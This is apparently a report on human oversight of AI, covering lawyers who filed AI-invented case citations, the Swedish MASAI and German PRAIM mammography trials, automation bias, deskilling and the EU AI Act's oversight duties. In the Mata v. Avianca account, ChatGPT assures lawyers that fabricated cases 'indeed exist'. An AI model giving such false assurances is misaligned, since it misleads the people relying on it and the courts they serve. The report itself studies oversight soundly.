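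This answers Thierer only in part. Monitoring also costs money, and none of these writers has measured the costs and savings of control across a range of real systems. The claim that control pays for itself is the least well supported of the four premises, though it is more plausible when an organisation matches its controls to the stakes. Even the US government's 2025 memorandum on speeding up its own use of AI keeps minimum safeguards for high-impact systems (described in a later section).

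Monitoring also doesn't help if the flaw is invisible in use or the first failure is irreversible. In those cases, the two years in the example could become ten, and a 3% probability of a flaw would be enough to justify the test. Sifakis thinks AI in critical roles is often such a case, because nobody can explain how the system reaches its results. He complains that big technology companies and US authorities want developers to certify their own products. The developer loses most by waiting, so a hospital should be more sceptical of the developer's estimate of *p* than of anyone else's.

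## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Lawyers were still filing citations invented by AI in late 2026, more than three years after a New York case made the danger widely known. Almost all lawyers must have known about it by then, so the profession is a good test of what risk awareness achieves. Citations to court decisions should also be among the easiest AI outputs to control. Anyone with a legal database can look one up in minutes, a named lawyer signs each filing, and the judge can punish whoever signed. Looking up a citation also introduces hardly any errors, whereas the reviewer in the first section overturned correct decisions.

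### How a language model invents a decision

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) contrasts this with a database of verified decisions. If a user asks for a ruling on airline liability, the model may reproduce a real one that appeared often in its training text. If it has little to reproduce, it can still fill in the usual pattern of two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year, even if no such decision exists.

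Developers also tend to train and grade models in ways that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six language models on excerpts from US court opinions, asking them to pick the correct summary of a cited decision or answer "none of these". Demir removed the correct summary from 1,670 items, and the models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of them. These were inexpensive models working with little or no reasoning, and stronger ones may do better.

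An invented citation can fool a hurried reader, who judges it by its format. That used to be reasonable, since anyone who typed out a full citation had normally found it somewhere. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who keeps a database of filings with invented citations, told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to know whether one exists is to check.

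In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that ChatGPT had offered free users by default between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave the models 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

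Even the lowest of these rates is dangerous. If a brief has 20 citations and each independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, there is a 22% chance that the brief contains at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate, the chance is 74%. At the lower rate, a lawyer who checks every citation in three briefs will find nothing wrong almost half the time, and may decide that checking is a waste of effort.

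### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose firm had limited access to federal decisions, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply on 1 March 2023 without properly checking it. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist.

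Midpage's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* reports that Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they could not find several of the cases, and that in April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them. He filed extracts, which also came from ChatGPT. According to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the lawyers had received an assurance from ChatGPT that the cases "indeed exist". Schwartz admitted the truth only on 25 May. Inner City Press (2023) recorded his explanation at the hearing: "I thought Chat GPT was a search engine".

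In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Judge Castel (2023) ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to each judge whom the fake opinions named as author. He saw nothing improper in using AI as such. Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT* notes that he would not have punished them if they had owned up at once. Schwartz did not know that the tool could invent cases. LoDuca had the authority to stop the filing, but did not check it closely enough to see that he should stop it.

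Two years later a homelessness case against the London borough of Haringey raised the same problem in England. The claimant's barrister cited five fake authorities. Regan (2025) points out in *The insider* that nobody had given an accepted explanation of where they came from, though AI seemed the likely source. The barrister and the solicitors conducting the case, at Haringey Law Centre, should have checked them. In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie, in the High Court, made the barrister and the law centre pay part of the council's costs (*Frederick Ayinde -v- The London Borough of Haringey*, 2025).

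Two senior judges then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court. Their ruling of 6 June, the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), also dealt with a solicitor who had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Of the 45 decisions cited in that case, 18 did not exist. The judges did not start contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, because written guidance had not been enough.

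### What the database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough, though the list includes a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It excludes fake citations unrelated to AI.

By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Lawyers were involved in a minority of them. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) breaks down the 1,345 cases known in April 2026: 803 involved people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. The pattern is similar in Britain, where the barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 confirmed, suspected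 or disputed entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms.

The database is a poor measure of how common these filings are. It misses every false citation that nobody caught, and it covers the United States best because court records there are easier to search. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the number of American entries with roughly 40 million US cases since January 2023 and finds one entry for every 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the real number is almost certainly higher. The rate is also of little use for judging the risk in a particular brief, because many of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI.

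Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and he has little reason to play them down, since he has developed a citation checker. His count for 2026 fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest number will probably rise, because entries arrive late. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May, but current figures imply that courts had decided roughly 1,630 by then. The fall of about a fifth between the first and third quarters is more reliable.

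He largely credits better models. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support for this, summarising a *Nature* report on an analysis that had not been peer-reviewed. However, the analysis concerned academic rather than legal references, and Liu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1.

### Knowing the risk and missing the error

After *Mata*, the programmer Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers, but he later called this naive (*AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025). In October 2026, Ott wrote in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that every lawyer knew the story.

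A lawyer can know in general that AI invents citations and still fail to recognise a specific false one, because it looks just like a real one. One example is a Louisiana lawyer who was punished in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, a law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in his first draft. This was a better warning than a training course could give, because it concerned his own document. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct the quotations, assumed that the new version was sound and filed it without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse".

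Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a worse case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. A lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

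People may not notice that they are reading AI output. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited a case that did not exist to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the extract quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

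### Haste, delegation, legal products and small fines

Lack of time is a common excuse. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a South Carolina lawyer with forty years' experience who hurriedly drafted a motion over a weekend and added cases from Microsoft's Copilot. Checking that 20 cases exist might take 20 minutes. Reading enough of each to see whether it supports the argument could take 10 minutes a case, or more than three hours, which may be all the time the AI had saved. Citing a real authority that does not support the point is a common error. Demir reports that it occurred in 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database. Liu and colleagues add that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

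Delegation also contributes, for judges as well as lawyers. A law clerk used AI on a Mississippi federal judge's order, which cited a nonexistent appeal decision and statements from fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to another judge. But junior staff don't fully explain the errors, since in Louisiana the clerk found them and the lawyer let new ones through. LoDuca and the Louisiana lawyer both signed work from a colleague or a machine without checking it.

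Some lawyers trust AI products made for legal research, which retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading products of this kind. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking points of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. But the AFP report found that most offenders had used mainstream chatbots, so misplaced trust in specialist tools explains only part of the problem.

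Fines are usually small. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) puts recorded penalties at more than $1.15 million, an average of about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 US cases from January 2025 to June 2026. Liu and colleagues quote judges who say that lesser sanctions have not deterred people. But some lawyers file new fake citations even when a judge is already watching them. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a lawyer at one of the largest US firms asked the court to reconsider a ruling that had exposed her errors, and her request contained even more errors. Her firm paid over $55,000 in the other side's fees. She had good reason to be careful the second time, so automation bias is a more likely explanation for that filing than weak penalties.

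### Are careless lawyers the cause?

Clio argues that lawyers must check AI's work just as they must check a typist's or a junior lawyer's, so existing rules are probably enough. On this view, lawyers filed invented citations because they were careless. That places the blame fairly, since every lawyer described here could have looked the cases up.

Carelessness does not explain the increase. Lawyers were careless before 2022 as well, but Liu and colleagues found that invented citations were then rare. A careless lawyer could get a page number wrong, but making up a whole decision took effort and usually an intention to deceive, and with AI it takes neither. Fabricated references have also become more common in science. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports on a study of papers in the medical database PubMed, which found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.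 Workers in other fields also leave AI output unchecked. In the 47-country survey, two-thirds of the employees using AI had relied on its output without evaluating it.

Both causes are therefore necessary. A law firm can discipline careless staff, but it should choose its tools and procedures expecting that some staff will sometimes be careless.

### What courts and firms now require

In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association asks lawyers to know the risks of generative AI, verify all of its output and supervise its use. US judges have issued more than 100 orders, ranging from bans on AI-generated filings to requirements to disclose AI use. Florida has changed its court rules so that filers must verify in their filings that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, and Demir describes similar proposals in California and Texas. Many firms also restrict staff to approved tools,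 require training and make a named lawyer responsible for each filing.

There is little evidence that any of this works. The count fell in 2026 as such rules spread, but models were improving too, and nobody has separated the two effects. Training, like the AI literacy that the EU AI Act calls for, mainly provides general awareness, which the Louisiana lawyer already had. Lawyers may also sign a certificate without doing the checks it describes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces a ruling on a New York lawyer who swore that she had manually checked case names and citations against legal databases. The court found this obviously false for the filings in question and fined her $2,500. Requiring a link to each decision in an official database would be harder to evade, though it would prove only that the case exists.

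Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 that could search legal databases. It found 84.4% of the false citations overall and 83.2% of those that misrepresented what a case had decided. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were wrong. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary lookup, which is much less serious than citing a fake case in court. But a lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would still miss about one error in six.

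## Breast cancer screening with AI in Sweden

An organisation can check everything and look twice at what software flags, instead of checking only what the software flags. Researchers in southern Sweden tested this approach in a trial of more than 100,000 women, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). A radiologist looked at every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and software determined whether a second radiologist would look too. The researchers randomly assigned women to this procedure or to ordinary screening, so the trial gives unusually good evidence on the effects of concentrating human control where the risk is highest.

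### Ordinary double reading

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading in an analysis of earlier studies cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report from the MASAI trial. That is one more cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings.

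In the region where the trial took place, the second reader can see what the first one concluded. If a case is difficult, two radiologists discuss it at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. With ordinary reading, about three in four recalled women did not have cancer.

Even when two radiologists read each mammogram, they miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. When radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20–30% of these cases, which suggests that better reading could have caught those cancers earlier.

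### The MASAI procedure

Each examination went through these steps:

1. A radiographer took two images of each breast. The hospital's image archive then assigned the examination at random to AI-supported or ordinary reading. The radiologists knew which it was, but the woman and the radiographer did not.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
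3. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
4. The radiologist could see the score from the start, but first read the images without any marks on them. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the radiologist then looked at the places that Transpara had marked as suspicious. Lower scores came without marks, because too many marks could distract readers and cause false alarms.
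5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. The instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The software's risk score determined whether one or two people read each woman's mammogram, but the software could not clear or recall anyone itself.

The researchers added some safeguards. When Transpara failed to process an examination, which happened 306 times in the first 40,000, the radiologists went back to ordinary reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers would check the cancers found and could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. In the meantime, they watched the recall rate, since a drop could mean that readers were missing cancers.

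### Attention by risk score

At that safety check, Lång and colleagues had scores and outcomes for 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| None (software failed) | 306 | 2 | 0 | – |

The 7% of examinations with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. A second reading is much more likely to be useful for these examinations than for examinations in general.

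The Transpara software put 490 examinations in its extra-high group, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer, and declined to recall the other 301. This is good evidence that the radiologists used their authority to overrule the software, but the safety check came too early to show whether any of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

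### Cancers, recalls and workload

The trial passed its safety check and continued to full size. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. The researchers randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates for the full trial, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

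| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Safety check** | | |
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 617 | 614 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| **Full trial** | | |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
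| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

At the safety check, AI-supported reading had found 41 more cancers, with 3 more false alarms. The difference in cancers found could still have been due to chance, but the evidence was much stronger in the full trial, where the detection rate was 29% higher with AI support.

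The number of readings fell by 44%. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour. Jean-Philippe Masson, who heads the French radiologists' federation, doubts that such tools save time. In Știrile ProTV's *Studiu*, he points to recent American studies and says that radiologists must still correct the AI's diagnosis. His objection applies better to tools that only add marks for a radiologist to check than to MASAI, where the saving came from doing fewer second readings.

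### What non-inferiority means

The researchers mainly aimed to show that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* to ordinary reading, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the risk of missed cancers against the reduction in work.

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the other group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. The procedure narrowly passed because the upper end of this range is below 1.20. The range also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also describes the 12% reduction as non-significant. Stephen Duffy, an emeritus professor of cancer screening in London,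 told AFP that the procedure is as safe as two human readers but that the reduction needs further confirmation.

If the true ratio were 1.18, AI-supported reading would lead to one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women screened. The margin is a risk tolerance of the kind NIST asks organisations to set, and here too the people who set it would not bear the risk themselves. The women could refuse, but the trial enrolled them by default, and only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out.

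The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Judging by the rates, AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers in the full trial, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI probably found some of the others earlier than the next screening would have. Others might never have caused harm. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. At the safety check, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some cancers of this kind never do. The European panel is more optimistic, because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, because they will find fewer cancers if AI mainly finds them earlier.

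### The limits of one trial

All the readings took place at one hospital unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and one version of an AI program. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might do worse when it removes the second reader.

Even the software's settings did not carry over exactly to the trial. Transpara's developers had calibrated it so that each score from 1 to 10 would go to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. About 1,100 fewer examinations therefore got a second reader than the calibration implied. The trial still went well, but a clinic that copies the threshold without checking its own scores won't know how much human review it has removed.

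The radiologists also used the score and the marks together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so MASAI compares two ways of organising human control but can't measure what human control adds to the software. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It is unclear whether the procedure is worth its price, because the economic analysis was still under way when the final results appeared, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

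### PRAIM in Germany

Some of these gaps are smaller in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that kept both readers. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, labelled more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be clear, the software's "safety net" showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

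Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their decision after 1,077. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women, though the other reader might have spotted some of these cancers anyway. AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for ordinary reading, and slightly fewer women were recalled.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the normal examinations with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis. Before the correction the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain depends on it. Their tests suggest that the correction works, but Vara is also among the authors'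 affiliations. PRAIM is best read as support for MASAI's finding on detection under more varied conditions. It has not yet shown how AI use affects interval cancers.

### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

Automation bias could undo these gains if radiologists stop looking carefully. Lång and colleagues tried to use the bias to their advantage. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them less likely to dismiss cancers. After the safety check, they concluded that the scores had done no harm because the rate of false alarms had not risen. But trusting a low score too much leads to missed cancers, which the false alarm rate does not measure, so the later result on interval cancers is the more relevant reassurance.

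Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions have produced much worse results. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI product was suggesting ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

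The experiment shows that expertise does not fully protect radiologists, but the figures can't be applied to a clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a real product should make. It is unclear how the high error rate affected the results, because frequent errors give a reader more chances to be misled but also more reason to become suspicious.

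A newer experiment more directly tests a danger in MASAI, where most examinations carried a low risk score and no marks, so readers might overlook cancers that the AI had missed. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, so Sánchez treats it only as a warning sign.

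Training may not solve this. In another trial in his review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, it did about equal damage. The ordinary Swedish procedure, in which the second reader sees the first one's conclusion, therefore carries some of the same risk.

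### Colonoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy screening, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them while it is switched on. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40% to 55%.

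In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced it into routine work. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

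The decline may have other explanations, because the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, or to examination with or without AI. If doctors tended to use AI on patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had measured, but adjustment can't remove unmeasured ones. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have become less attentive without their usual prompts, which might be easier to reverse.

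Even if the decline is real, it does not show that patients are worse off overall. Suppose AI adds 9 percentage points when it is on, as it did in a less favourable randomised trial, and doctors do 6 points worse when it is off. A clinic would then do better overall if it used AI in more than 40% of examinations. These numbers come from different countries and doctors, so this is only a rough guide. The loss would matter most if the AI broke down or a hospital had to withdraw a faulty product.

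Sánchez's search found no comparable study for mammography, and MASAI was poorly suited to detecting deskilling. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read with or without AI, so about half of their sessions were unaided. These sessions gave them the kind of practice that Bainbridge thought operators of automated plants would lose. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every examination do not get that practice.

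### Monitoring, practice and staged introduction

Screening programmes can reduce automation bias by controlling when the radiologist sees the AI's result. The German software showed its alert only after the radiologist had made a decision. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement from an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found anything. This protects the radiologists' independence but does not reduce the number of readings they do.

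Monitoring has to cover the software as well as the people. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times, while monitoring the AI's output live. In Malmö, the researchers are storing the trial's mammograms to test new versions of the software on women whose outcomes they already know. A radiologist reading one examination after another can't monitor the software in these ways. Sánchez gives the example of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone tested it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases, and doctors who saw one alert at a time had no good way of noticing.

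To address deskilling, Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, and records of how often they disagree with it. He says this proposal still needs testing. A screening unit could choose unaided sessions at random, as the trial did with a die, but make them a smaller share, perhaps one in ten, and compare the results over time. Women in the unaided sessions might lose the benefit of AI, unless a second reader then checks their mammograms with it.

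MASAI is a model for introducing AI in stages, with an early check and a rule for stopping. In PRAIM, radiologists received training before Vara switched on the predictions. Ordinary adoption may be less careful. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Lund University that it is "a rather low bar to get started", since in principle a region only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Installation is that simple, but a region has more to set up if it also wants to know whether its radiologists still catch what the software misses.

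### Should one reader remain?

AI alone may read mammograms about as well as a radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI performed similarly to radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening examinations. AI has also been accepted without a human reader elsewhere in medicine. A system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes met the US regulator's targets in a trial of 900 patients, with no specialist checking its results on the spot.

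The case for keeping a radiologist involved is still strong for high-scoring mammograms. If MASAI had automatically recalled everyone in the extra-high group, 354 women without cancer would have had further tests. The radiologists reduced that number to 53. Because they make the final decision, the patient also has a doctor who is responsible for it, while Lång and colleagues consider the legal and ethical questions about AI reading mammograms alone unsettled.

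The case for having radiologists read examinations is much weaker for scores of 1 to 7. These examinations accounted for about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group. Radiologists found 6 cancers among them and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer, or about 42 for each cancer found. Here they resemble the reviewer in the first section, who adds more errors than they remove. A missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary recall, but perhaps not 42 times worse, and the readings also take up scarce staff time. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and AI-supported screening would have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary reading, instead of 17.6% more.

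That calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final MASAI paper, said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial can't support this because health professionals were involved in every group. Leaving low-scoring examinations to AI alone would need another randomised trial, again with interval cancers as the main outcome.

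It would also need a way to notice if the software got worse. Rereading a sample would not be enough, because only about one in 5,000 low-scoring examinations involves a cancer, and a radiologist who reread 5% of the 30,464 would expect to find 0.3 cancers. Tracking interval cancers by risk score would be more informative, but the results would take up to two years. Sudden shifts in the distribution of scores would be visible sooner, but would show only that something had changed.

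The most persuasive reason to accept these difficulties is that radiologists could do more good elsewhere. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes how researchers at the Karolinska Institute use AI to pick out a small group of women who have had a normal mammogram but may have a cancer that it missed. Magnetic resonance imaging finds more tumours than mammography, but takes too many resources to offer to everyone. A radiologist who spends an hour on 50 low-scoring mammograms, with about a 1% chance of finding a cancer, could spend that hour on the women picked out by AI instead.

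## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The researchers in Malmö chose for themselves how radiologists would check the software. The European Union's AI Act turns much of that choice into a legal duty. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a product that already needs outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device, is usually high-risk, and this would normally include software that reads mammograms. AI is also high-risk when it has certain uses in eight listed areas, which include hiring, education, law enforcement and border control.

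Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a guide for businesses, gives the example of a sandwich chain that food inspectors can visit unannounced, although no comparable regime covers the AI system that screens its job applicants' CVs. Under the Act, the CV software's maker is the provider and the sandwich chain is the deployer. Once the rules apply, either company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

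The chain can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter look at the results. A second Mondaq article summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, which say that a system stays high-risk even with a human reviewer, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. EU data protection law, by contrast, restricts only automated decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer does anything useful.

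### Who must do what

Four articles of the Act address human control, risk awareness and risk management. Article 4 covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems. The other three apply only to high-risk systems.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management system for as long as the product is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page follows much the same cycle as the NIST framework but is binding. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and updates the analysis with what it learns after the sale. It must design risks out where technically feasible, control those that remain, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. Before the sale, it must test the product against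 metrics and thresholds fixed in advance.

The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment, but for CV software it will normally be the provider, because the Act does not require outside certification for hiring uses. Sifakis's complaint about developers who certify their own products applies here.

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to do this. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for deployers, and the table shows the main ones alongside the provider's duties.

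| | Provider (Articles 9 and 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identifies and reduces them, and judges what remains | Follows the instructions, and checks that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Overseers | Builds in the tools they need, or specifies measures for the deployer to take | Assigns people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Monitoring | Reviews risks using data collected after the sale | Watches the system in use and keeps its logs for at least six months |
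| Stopping | Includes a stop button or something similar | Suspends use and alerts the provider and the authorities if correct use may still create a serious risk |
| People affected | Considers children and other vulnerable groups | Tells workers, and the people about whom it makes decisions |

The weak point of this division is workload. The provider designs the oversight without knowing how busy the recruiter will be. The sandwich chain knows how busy she is but may not know how long a proper check takes. Article 26 leaves the chain free to organise its own staff, and neither article limits how many applicants one person may review in an hour.

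### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the recruiter they would mean roughly this:

- She understands what the software can and can't do, and can monitor it for anomalies. She knows, for example, that it copes badly with foreign qualifications.
- She remains aware of automation bias when she looks at the ranking.
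- She interprets the output correctly, so she doesn't read a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant will do the job well.
- She can disregard, override or reverse the ranking, or decide not to use it for a particular vacancy.
- She can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

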